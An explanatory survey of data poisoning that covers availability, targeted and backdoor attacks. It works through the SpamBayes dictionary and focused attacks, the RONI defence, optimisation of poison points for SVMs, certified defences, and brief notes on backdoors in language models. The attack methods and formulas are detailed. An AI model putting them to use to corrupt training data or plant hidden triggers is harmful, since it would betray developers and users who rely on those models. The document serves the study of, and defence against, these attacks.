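# Data poisoning by objective: availability, targeted and backdoor attacks

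## Poisoning and the three objectives

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds examples to the training set or alters existing ones so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers have pursued three broad objectives. An availability attack makes the model worse overall. A targeted attack makes it wrong on a few chosen inputs without affecting its behavior on others. A backdoor attack makes it misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern of pixels, a phrase or some other condition the attacker chose in advance.

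The subject grew out of computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists a few real incidents. Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot in 2016 after it had learned from Twitter users for less than a day. Spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to mis-train its spam filter. Someone fed VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, near-copies of a piece of ransomware so that it would misclassify the whole family. All of these systems kept learning from data the public sent them.

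### Training, testing and tampering

Take a classifier that reads street signs. Its training set is a collection of photographs, each with a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". The model is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, which turns a photograph into a label. Training means searching for parameters that make the loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the search like this, for a training set $D$ of inputs $x$ with labels $y$:

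$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f(x), y)$$

Each training example adds one term to the loss, and training lowers the total. An example that an attacker plants adds its term in the same way as a legitimate one, so poisoning requires no other vulnerability.

Developers test a model on labelled examples held back from training and count how many it gets right. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right among ordinary inputs that no attacker has modified. The usual reason for trusting that number is an assumption Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, which is that future inputs will come from the same distribution as past ones. A poisoner deliberately makes the training set unrepresentative.

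Poisoning corrupts a model's training data, whereas evasion alters an input to a model already in use, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph until the model misclassifies it. Evasion exploits weaknesses left by normal training without changing the model. Poisoning creates a fault in the model itself, which remains wherever the model is used. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data first and later with an input, as in evasion.

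### One formula for three objectives

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, offer a notation that covers all three objectives. $A$ is the learning algorithm, $D$ is the honest data, and $A(D)$ is the model trained on that data. The attacker adds a set $D_p$ of $m$ examples, and the developer unknowingly trains $A(D \cup D_p)$ instead. The poison count is $m$, and the poison rate is $m$ as a share of all the training examples.

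The attacker then cares about two distributions of inputs. On the target distribution the model should fail. On the collateral distribution it should go on working, because a model that visibly breaks will not stay in use. Jagielski and colleagues write out the damage for a subgroup of inputs. Let $\text{err}_Q(f)$ be the share of inputs from an arbitrary distribution $Q$ that a model $f$ gets wrong. The same difference then reads:

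$$\text{Damage}(Q) = \text{err}_Q\big(A(D\cup D_p)\big) - \text{err}_Q\big(A(D)\big)$$

Damage is therefore the error rate of the poisoned model minus the error rate of the model the developer would otherwise have had. An attacker wants high damage on the target distribution, near-zero damage on the collateral distribution, and a small $m$. The three objectives differ only in their target and collateral distributions.

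| Objective | Target distribution | Collateral distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | all ordinary inputs | none |
| Targeted | a few chosen inputs | all ordinary inputs except those few |
| Backdoor | all ordinary inputs with the trigger added | all ordinary inputs |

If a model reads street signs, the availability attacker wants it to misread signs in general. The targeted attacker wants it to classify one particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The backdoor attacker wants it to misread any sign that bears a certain mark and to read signs without the mark correctly.

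There is no sharp line between availability and targeted attacks. An attacker can widen the target from one photograph to all photographs taken at night, and then to every input. Jagielski and colleagues attacked subgroups of faces, film reviews and census records, and describe their method as an interpolation between the two types of attack. Backdoors fall outside this range because adding a trigger produces inputs that ordinary data may never contain. The attacker can therefore target any input by adding the trigger, and still leave ordinary performance intact.

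The formula has to be adapted to fit some cases. It treats all mistakes alike, whereas *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, separates attacks meant to cause any wrong answer from attacks meant to cause a specific one. A backdoor attacker usually wants a specific output, called the payload, and researchers then report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. The formula is also harder to apply to language models, because most prompts have no single correct label $y$. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned language models, keeps the formula's two slots but changes what is counted. An attack succeeds if the attacker's content appears in answers to one kind of task while answers to other tasks stay as good as a clean model's.

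Some attackers alter existing examples instead of adding new ones, in which case the altered set replaces $D \cup D_p$. In Yu and Sakuma's *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), for example, data owners make imperceptible changes to their own images. An attack can also make a model unavailable without causing it to make more mistakes. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer.

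### Where the classes come from

The three classes descend from an older scheme that had more room in it. Barreno and colleagues described attacks along three axes. Influence separates attacks on the training process from attacks that merely probe a finished model. Security violation separates integrity from availability. Specificity runs from targeted to indiscriminate, and they insisted that it was a continuous spectrum. Their running example was an intrusion detector, a program that sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. An integrity attack gets hostile traffic through as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, false alarms included, that administrators switch the detector off. For attacks on training, violation and specificity together give four cells:

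| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | let one specific intrusion through | make the system unusable for one person or service |
| Indiscriminate | let some intrusion through, no matter which | make the system unusable for everybody |

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues separates availability poisoning from integrity attacks, which include targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and model poisoning (where the attacker edits the parameters directly). Vassilev and colleagues say the survey by Cinà and colleagues inspired their classes. That survey lists violation and specificity as separate axes, but it also sorts attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor. Both works pair availability with "indiscriminate" and integrity mostly with "a few samples", which leaves two of the four combinations of violation and specificity without a name.

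A targeted availability attack denies service to a single victim, for example by getting an intrusion detector to reject one company's legitimate traffic. Researchers have had to reinvent this idea. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) criticizes earlier availability attacks for aiming only at overall accuracy, and extends them to single classes.

Indiscriminate integrity attacks also don't fit any of the three objectives. The Gmail spammers' attack belongs here, since presumably they didn't care which spam got through. An attack that Vassilev and colleagues classify under availability arguably belongs here too. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector then misses real attacks. In the 2006 terminology, this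 is an integrity violation. The detector could seem to its operators to be working normally, so anyone who expects an "availability" attack to cause a visible breakdown could miss it.

The meaning of "integrity" has broadened since 2006, when an integrity attack was one that caused false negatives, meaning hostile inputs classed as harmless. That definition suits a detector but makes little sense for a program that tells cats from dogs. NIST's definition covers any interference that makes predictions serve the adversary's objective. The term probably had to broaden once researchers moved from security tools to image classifiers, but they did not all broaden it in the same way.

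Many writers count backdoors as integrity attacks. *Wild Patterns* (2017) does so, and *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) explains that backdoors also aim to cause specific misclassifications through training. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) follow the same usage. Others separate the two. *PoisHygiene* (2020) puts backdoors in one category and integrity and availability attacks together in another, and Yu and Sakuma list "integrity attack" and "backdoor attack" as separate types. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) describes an integrity attack simply as planting a backdoor, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. A defence "against integrity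 attacks" may therefore have been tested against backdoors, attacks on chosen inputs or both, and readers have to check which.

Other terms also vary between papers. Yu and Sakuma use "availability attack" only for changes too faint to see and call cruder attacks "indiscriminate", while most authors use the two terms interchangeably. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, "attack objective" means the part of an example that the attacker changes (the label, the input or both), and "attack goal" means what the attacker wants to achieve.

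### What the attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have. The three that matter most for data poisoning are control over the training examples, their labels, and the inputs that the finished model receives. The other three are control over the model's parameters, control over the source code, and the ability to query the model.

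A targeted attack is almost trivial if the attacker controls the labels. The attacker inserts several copies of the target with the wrong label, and the model learns that label. But a person reviewing the training set might notice the mislabeled copies, and in many settings the attacker can't assign labels. For example, people who submit files to a malware-analysis service choose the files, but antivirus engines or other outside methods label them. Much of the research on targeted poisoning therefore concerns clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has a label that a human checker would accept as correct. The attacker changes the input slightly, without changing what it plainly shows, and relies on how the model represents inputs internally to do the harm. Because of this restriction, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

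The three objectives require different amounts of knowledge of, and control over, the inputs the trained model will receive. A targeted attacker has to know the exact input in advance, since poison made for one photograph may not work on another of the same object. An availability attacker needs only a general idea of what inputs will look like. A backdoor attacker does not need to know the particular input, but must get the trigger into it.

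According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That holds for an artificial trigger such as a patch of pixels. It is less clear for what *Securing AI Systems* calls a semantic attack, where the trigger is a combination of ordinary things; its example is a classifier that labels an image "car" whenever the image shows both a bird and a human. An attacker could wait for such an image to appear instead of altering one, but then couldn't choose when the attack happens. With a public chatbot, control of test data is easy to get anyway, because anyone can type a phrase into a prompt.

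Attackers also differ in how much of the training they control. Some contribute data that a developer later collects, whether to train a model from scratch or to fine-tune an existing one. Others run the training for a client, and a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor directly. Cinà and colleagues point out that an ordinary availability attack makes no sense for such a trainer, because the client would test the model and reject it.

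### Four places to look

A defender can examine the training data, the trained model, the live inputs, or the aggregate accuracy on a test set. Cinà and colleagues sort defences into six families, and five of them work on one of the first three places. (The sixth, robust training, changes the learning procedure to limit the pull of any bad example, whether or not anyone finds it.)

Data sanitization means inspecting the training data and removing suspicious examples before training starts. In principle it can catch attacks with any of the three objectives, but it assumes that poisoned examples look different from clean ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that it works better when the poison makes up a relatively large part of the data, and poorly against stealthy attacks. Geiping and colleagues raise a more basic problem. An attacker can design the poison to minimise any measure of oddness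 that a defender uses as a filter.

Defenders who inspect the trained model mostly look for backdoors. One method, trigger reconstruction, searches for a pattern that reliably causes misclassification when added to inputs. If a small pattern does this, the model is suspect. The method generally assumes that the pattern is fixed, but newer triggers may not be. Targeted attacks are much harder to find by inspection because they use no trigger pattern, and the inspector does not know which single input the model gets wrong.

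Checking live inputs is the defender's last chance to catch a backdoor, since the trigger must eventually appear in one. Geiping and colleagues describe a check that combines a suspect image with clean ones. The prediction for an ordinary image tends to change when this is done, so if it doesn't, a trigger may be forcing it. Such filters can't detect a targeted attack, because the target input is unmodified and contains no trigger.

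Aggregate accuracy is the easiest measure to check, and developers already check it. Vassilev and colleagues consider availability attacks usually detectable from standard performance measures, but Geiping and colleagues say that defenders against integrity attacks have "no real way of noticing".

Suppose a developer has a test set of 10,000 items and a model that normally gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 mistakes. An availability attack that raises the error rate to 20% produces 2,000 mistakes, 1,500 more than usual. Chance moves the count by only about 22 from one test set to the next (the standard deviation, $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}$), so the increase is far too large to be bad luck. This comparison requires clean test items and a known normal error rate. If the training and test sets came from the same poisoned source, the test would score some of the model's errors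 as correct. Barreno and colleagues also warn that gradual attacks on a model that learns continuously may be hard to detect.

If the attack affects only a kind of input that occurs once in 100,000, the chance that the test set of 10,000 items contains even one is $1-(1-1/100{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 9.5%. The rest of the time, the developer sees the same results a clean model would have given. When such an input does appear, it usually adds a single mistake, which is far smaller than the normal scatter of 22. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer would need a test set of about 300,000 items, and would still have to notice the mistake the attack caused. Barreno and colleagues suggested a special test set containing known intrusions and variants of them, which helps where the defender can guess what an attacker would target.

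A secret trigger is even rarer in test data. If the trigger is a string of ten random lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities. In a test set of 10,000 texts made of random letters, each with 1,000 places where the string could begin, the chance of finding it anywhere is about one in 14 million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) warns that typical evaluations can fail to detect backdoors in language models.

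These odds hold only if the attacker chooses a rare trigger. Researchers have used sunglasses to trigger backdoors in face recognition. If one face in a hundred in the test set wears sunglasses, a backdoor that always fires would make the model misclassify about 100 items. Roughly five of those would have been wrong anyway, so the backdoor adds about 95 mistakes, more than four times the normal scatter.

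## A spam filter made unusable: SpamBayes, 2008

By 2008, the open-source spam filter SpamBayes had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. That year, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in Berkeley, showed that strangers could disable it by sending it email. The paper described two poisoning attacks that made the filter discard legitimate mail, whereas most earlier attacks on spam filters disguised spam so that it would get through.

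An attacker might want a filter to misclassify good mail as spam for at least two reasons. If a filter loses enough good mail, its owner will switch it off or keep searching the spam folder, and will see the spammer's advertisements either way. A company competing for a contract might want the filter to hide a rival's bid in the spam folder before the client reads it.

### From word counts to a verdict

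SpamBayes labels each message as spam, as "ham" (legitimate mail) or as unsure. It first splits the message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of web addresses and headers. During training it counts how many spam and how many ham messages contain each token $w$, and computes a raw score:

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain $w$. A token found only in ham scores 0, and one found only in spam scores 1.

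Rare words cause trouble for this formula, because a word that has appeared in a single spam message already scores 1. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, therefore proposed mixing the raw score with a prior guess $x$:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages of either kind that contain the word, and $s$ sets the weight of the guess. By default $x$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 1, so the guess counts as much as one message.

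Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a certain word appears in 20 of the ham messages and in no spam. Its raw score is 0 and its smoothed score is $0.5/21$, or about 0.024, which strongly suggests legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word, and the recipient files them as spam. The word is now in 1.96% of the spam and 0.4% of the ham, so its raw score becomes $1.96/2.36$, or 0.831, and its smoothed score rises to 0.828, which suggests spam.

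The same 100 messages have very different effects on rare and common words:

| Ham messages containing the word (of 5,000) | Score before | Score after 100 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.828 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| 2,000 | 0.0002 | 0.047 |

Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the next message. An attacker can compensate by corrupting a great many of them.

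To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard statistical technique for pooling the results of several independent tests. With $n$ tokens, and $\chi^2_{2n}$ as the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, the calculation is:

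$$H=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big),\qquad S=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log\big(1-f(w)\big)\Big),\qquad I=\frac{1+H-S}{2}$$

$H$ drops towards 0 when many tokens point to ham, and $S$ drops towards 0 when many point to spam. The final score $I$ is therefore close to 0 for ham and close to 1 for spam. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is unsure. Robinson wanted messages with mixed evidence to score near the middle. His example is an email in which one friend forwards spam to another to discuss it.

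A legitimate message with ten significant words, each scoring 0.024, has a final score of practically 0. If an attacker raises all ten words to 0.828, the message scores 0.99 and goes to the spam folder. If the attacker raises only five, it scores about 0.20, which is high enough to be labeled unsure. An attacker who can guess half of a message's significant words can therefore do some damage.

According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, users generally agreed that the messages the filter marked as unsure were hard to classify. If ordinary mail gets the same label, users have to sort it by hand, which Nelson and colleagues consider nearly as bad as losing it to the spam folder.

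### Why strangers can add training data

Spam changes constantly, so a filter has to keep learning. Nelson and colleagues assume an organization that retrains SpamBayes periodically, perhaps every week, on all the mail its users receive. Anyone who knows a user's address can add to the training set by emailing that user. This is the contamination assumption. Under it, the attacker can write any message body but can't choose the headers, and every attack message enters the training set as spam.

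Because of the second limit, careful labelling does not help. The attack messages are unsolicited mail from a stranger, so spam is the correct label. This would now be called a clean-label attack. It doesn't need the subtle image manipulation usually associated with that term, because SpamBayes treats each word's appearance in a spam message as evidence that the word indicates spam.

### The dictionary attack

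In the dictionary attack, the attacker fills each message with as many words as possible that might appear in the victim's future mail. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, those words raise the spam scores of legitimate mail.

Nelson and colleagues tested it on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails based on mail from the energy company Enron. They drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, added attack messages, retrained the filter and tested it on mail it had not seen. They repeated this ten times with a different tenth held back for testing. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral thesis, gives the error rates after 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set:

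| Contents of each attack message | Ham labelled spam or unsure |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent words on Usenet | 19% |
| 98,568 words from the Aspell English dictionary | 18% |

Usenet was a network of public discussion groups, and its posts contain slang and misspellings that a dictionary leaves out, so 25,000 Usenet words did as much damage as a dictionary almost four times as long. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's mail and only has to guess what language it is in.

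The attack is larger than the 1% figure suggests, because each attack message is very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack using the Aspell dictionary contained seven times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the version using 25,000 Usenet words contained 1.8 times as many.

Leaving very long messages out of training forces an attacker to send more messages but doesn't rule out the attack, because, as Nelson points out, the dictionary can be split across several messages. With a limit of 5,000 words, each copy of the 25,000-word list would take five messages, so 101 copies would take 505, or nearly 5% of the training set. The Aspell dictionary would take about 2,000 messages, or roughly 17%. A strict limit also discards useful mail. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 tokens, but its compilers had removed many attachments, so real mail may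 run longer.

### The focused attack

The focused attack targets a single message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For instance, a dishonest contractor could send the client junk mail full of the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. After retraining, the filter is likely to divert the competitors' bids from the client's inbox. If the bids follow a standard template, the attacker can guess their wording more accurately.

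Nelson and colleagues treat this and the dictionary attack as two solutions to one problem. Let $\mathbf{p}$ list the probability of each word appearing in the victim's next legitimate message $\mathbf{m}$, as far as the attacker knows. The attacker chooses the attack message $\mathbf{a}$ that makes the expected spam score as high as possible:

$$\max_{\mathbf{a}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{m}\sim\mathbf{p}}\big[I_{\mathbf{a}}(\mathbf{m})\big]$$

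Adding one word to the attack does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score usually does not lower the message's score. The attacker should therefore include every word that might appear in the message. An attacker who knows nothing about the message has to include the whole language, but one who knows it exactly needs only its own words. The thesis notes that raising a word's score can occasionally lower the message's score, because SpamBayes considers only the most extreme tokens and the change can alter which ones count.

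In the first experiments, Nelson and colleagues targeted 20 legitimate emails and used inboxes of 5,000 messages. When the attacker used 300 attack messages and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) When the attacker used 100 attack messages and had a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

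The attack was more effective in Nelson's later version of the experiment. He used inboxes of 10,000 messages, gave the attacker a fixed fraction of each target's words instead of a random number, and excluded targets with 100 tokens or fewer. With half the words known and 101 attack messages in the training set, the filter labelled the target spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. He considers these results more accurate than the earlier ones, though they apply only to longer emails. With about the same number of attack messages, the best practical dictionary attack affected 37% of legitimate mail. The focused attack's messages were about as long as normal email, so a size limit would not stop them.

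The victim is less likely to notice a focused attack. If a filter misplaces a third of all good mail, the victim will notice within days. After a successful focused attack, the filter otherwise keeps working, and the only sign of trouble is a missing message that the recipient may not have been expecting.

On the 2006 axes, both attacks violate availability because they block legitimate mail. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted. The later three classes leave out targeted attacks on availability, such as the focused attack. Its method would put it with targeted attacks, but most authors now count those as integrity attacks, and that label could lead readers to overlook that the harm here is a lost message.

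### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests a message's effect on the filter before adding it to the training set. The defender draws 20 messages from existing training mail and trains a small filter on them, then trains another on the same 20 plus the candidate message. Both filters classify 50 other messages with known labels. The defender does this for five random draws, averages the difference in errors, and rejects the candidate if it increases errors too much.

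In a preliminary experiment, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of ham messages the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the test. The most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. The gap is clear, but the sample was small, and zero false alarms in 120 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. Splitting the dictionary across several messages might also help an attacker, because each message would do less damage by itself.

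RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam because it measures harm on past mail, and the focused attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose one legitimate message in 1,000 resembles the target. The chance that at least one of the five tests includes such a message is about 12%. If one does, the attack probably adds a single error to one test, which raises the average number of errors across the five tests by 0.2. Ordinary spam can raise it by 4.4, so no threshold separates the two. RONI tests each message by its effect on aggregate accuracy, and any such test can miss damage confined to a rare input.

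Their other defence keeps the poisoned emails in the training data and adjusts the filter's thresholds. The defender trains on half the mail, scores the other half, and picks the thresholds that best separate spam from ham. This could work because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, and a uniform shift leaves their order intact. In the experiment, the filter stopped labelling any ham as spam. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the inbox, so users would have lost most of the benefit of having a filter.

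*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) defends a naive Bayes filter, a close relative of SpamBayes, by separating the poison during training. The filter models spam as a mixture of two groups. Attack messages made of random dictionary words fell almost entirely into one group, and the model of real spam hardly changed. Accuracy stayed around 90% at every attack strength, while an ordinary naive Bayes filter's accuracy fell quickly. However, these attack messages were unlike normal spam as a group. A focused attacker could surround the chosen words with ordinary spam text, which might make the poison harder to separate.

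### Attacks on filters in use

Nelson's thesis reproduces a few real emails that resemble these attacks. Some contain many unusual words, and one repeats its words, perhaps to get past rules against messages with too many different words. Training on the emails full of rare words would probably have taught a filter to treat those words as signs of spam. The resemblance does not show that anyone sent the emails to poison a filter.

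The evidence of attempts to poison Gmail is firmer. Bursztein, who worked at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the SpamBayes attacks, which use correct labels and block legitimate mail, these used false labels to get spam into inboxes. The nearest equivalent in the SpamBayes research is pseudospam, a third attack from Nelson's thesis. The attacker sends harmless-looking messages with a spammer's typical headers, hoping that users will file them as legitimate. When users did, almost 90% of the attacker's later spam reached the victim, with the attacker controlling less than 10% of the training data.

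Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the attempts on Gmail succeeded, and he describes no dictionary or focused attack on it. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, while SpamBayes relied on word statistics alone, so SpamBayes's error rates are weak evidence of how such attacks would have affected Gmail. His advice to other developers includes limiting how much training data any small group of users can supply, and comparing each retrained classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic. He also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that a new classifier must handle correctly before launch. Like RONI, such a dataset can reveal filtering errors only on the kinds of message it contains.

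## Raising a support vector machine's error rate

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so an attacker can tell without calculation that more words do more damage. In most classifiers, however, the effect of one training example depends on all the others. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that an attacker can still compute a highly damaging example for a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier simple enough for the attacker to calculate how retraining will change it.

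An SVM sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It gives each input a score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, which is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, and the sign of the score determines the class. Training solves this problem:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}w^\top w+C\sum_{i}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big)$$

The second term is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example that scores at least 1 on the correct side and grows linearly as the score falls below 1. The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance between the two. The solution has the form $w=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where each $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$. Examples well inside their own class have $\alpha_i=0$, and deleting them would not change the solution. The rest are the support vectors. The limit on $\alpha_i$ is weak protection against poisoning, because $\alpha_i$ multiplies the example's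 features, so an example with extreme features can still move the weights a long way. SVMs can also draw curved boundaries by replacing the products $x_i^\top x_j$ with another similarity function $K(x_i,x_j)$, called a kernel.

### Anticipating the retraining

The attacker wants to add one point $x_c$, with a label $y_c$ fixed in advance, that will do the most harm after the victim retrains. To measure harm, the attacker collects a validation set of $m$ correctly labelled examples and looks for the point that makes the hinge loss on it as large as possible:

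$$\max_{x_c}\ L(x_c)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big),\qquad f_{x_c}=A\big(D\cup\{(x_c,y_c)\}\big)$$

This is a two-level optimisation. The attacker maximises the loss on the validation set, but each candidate point leads to a different trained model $f_{x_c}$, which the victim finds by solving its own minimisation problem. Retraining the model for every possible image would take far too long, so Biggio and colleagues start with one point and improve it in small steps.

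The attacker starts by copying an example from the class under attack and flipping its label. To damage the recognition of 7s, for instance, the attacker copies a 7 and labels it 1. The copy has to be a support vector, because otherwise moving it doesn't change the classifier and the search stalls. A mislabelled 7 is usually a support vector because it lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

The next step is to find the direction in which moving the point raises the loss fastest. Let $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)$, let $g_k=y_kf(x_k)-1$, and let $S$ be the set of training examples that lie exactly on the margin, where $g_i=0$. For each feature $u$ of the poison point, the gradient is:

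$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=-\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\Big(\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u}+\sum_{j\in S}Q_{kj}\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u}+y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial u}\Big)$$

(The final formula in the paper omits the minus sign.) The first term inside the brackets is the direct effect of moving the poison. The other two are indirect effects, because retraining also changes both the other examples' influence and the constant $b$.

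The attacker can calculate the indirect effects without retraining. In a trained SVM, every example in $S$ satisfies $g_i=0$, and the sum of all $\alpha_jy_j$ is zero. Both conditions must still hold after a tiny movement of the poison, which gives a set of linear equations:

$$\sum_{j\in S}Q_{ij}\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial u}+\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{ic}}{\partial u}+y_i\frac{\partial b}{\partial u}=0\ \ \text{for } i\in S,\qquad \sum_{j\in S}y_j\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial u}=0$$

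There are as many equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve for the changes in $\alpha_j$ and $b$ and substitute them into the gradient. The attacker then moves the poison a short distance $t$ in the gradient's direction, updates the SVM and repeats the calculation until the loss stops rising. The steps must be small because the equations assume that no example enters or leaves $S$. With a linear SVM, the loss can rise indefinitely as the poison moves away from the real data, so Biggio and colleagues also stop if it gets too far away.

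This kind of search can get stuck on a minor peak. To check whether theirs did, they used artificial data with two features and computed the damage from a poison point at every position in a square. In both examples, the search ended at a good local peak.

### One poisoned digit

Biggio and colleagues then tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each linear SVM had 100 training images and was tested on about 4,000. In their example runs, adding a single image to the training set raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search had blurred the original digit to look more like the class named on its false label. For example, the lower stroke of the 7 became straighter, like that of a 1.

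Each search began with an ordinary mislabelled image, so the first step of each run shows the effect of a single random label flip. The optimised images did significantly more damage. However, the results varied a lot between runs, and the training set was very small, at 100 images. The attacker also knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, although an attacker could substitute a similar dataset. They also call the need to control the label an important practical limitation.

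Some attackers can change labels but not inputs. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, studied how much damage such attackers could do by choosing which labels to flip. There are more than $10^{107}$ ways to choose 100 labels out of 500, so they used several shortcuts, one of which builds up groups of flips that do more harm together. On most of five real datasets, flipping 20% of the labels with these methods pushed the error rate to almost 50%, which is close to chance. Random flips barely reached 30%. Even random flips do harm because an SVM tries to reduce the loss on every mislabelled example. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that the hinge loss is not robust to uniformly random label errors.

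An attacker seems to do much more damage per poisoned example by designing the input than by flipping labels. In one of Xiao and colleagues' artificial examples, flipping 10% of the labels raised the error rate from 2.5% to 21.75%. Biggio and colleagues did similar damage with a single designed image, about 1% of the training data, though they used different data and a different kernel.

### How much damage can pass a filter

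One defence is to remove examples that look unlike the rest of their class. Testing such a filter against known attacks doesn't show that it will stop stronger ones, so Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated an approximate limit on the damage from any attack that adds points to the training set, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017).

They studied two filters together. The sphere filter discards examples too far from the average, or centroid, of their labelled class. The slab filter measures the distance only along the line between the two centroids. Let $F$ be the set of all possible examples that pass both filters, and suppose the attacker adds $\epsilon$ poisoned examples for every clean one. For any model $\theta$, the following quantity limits the loss the attacker can cause:

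$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The first term is the model's average loss on the $n$ clean examples. The second is the loss the poison would add if the attacker put all of it at the worst point that passes the filters. The victim trains by minimising the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's combined loss cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. Since losses are never negative, its loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ either.

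Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything that passes the filters. If the attacker adds 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the limit on the retrained SVM's average loss on clean data is $0.03+0.3\times0.2=0.09$. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the retrained SVM can misclassify at most 9% of the clean training examples. This limit holds as long as such a model exists, even if the defender never uses it.

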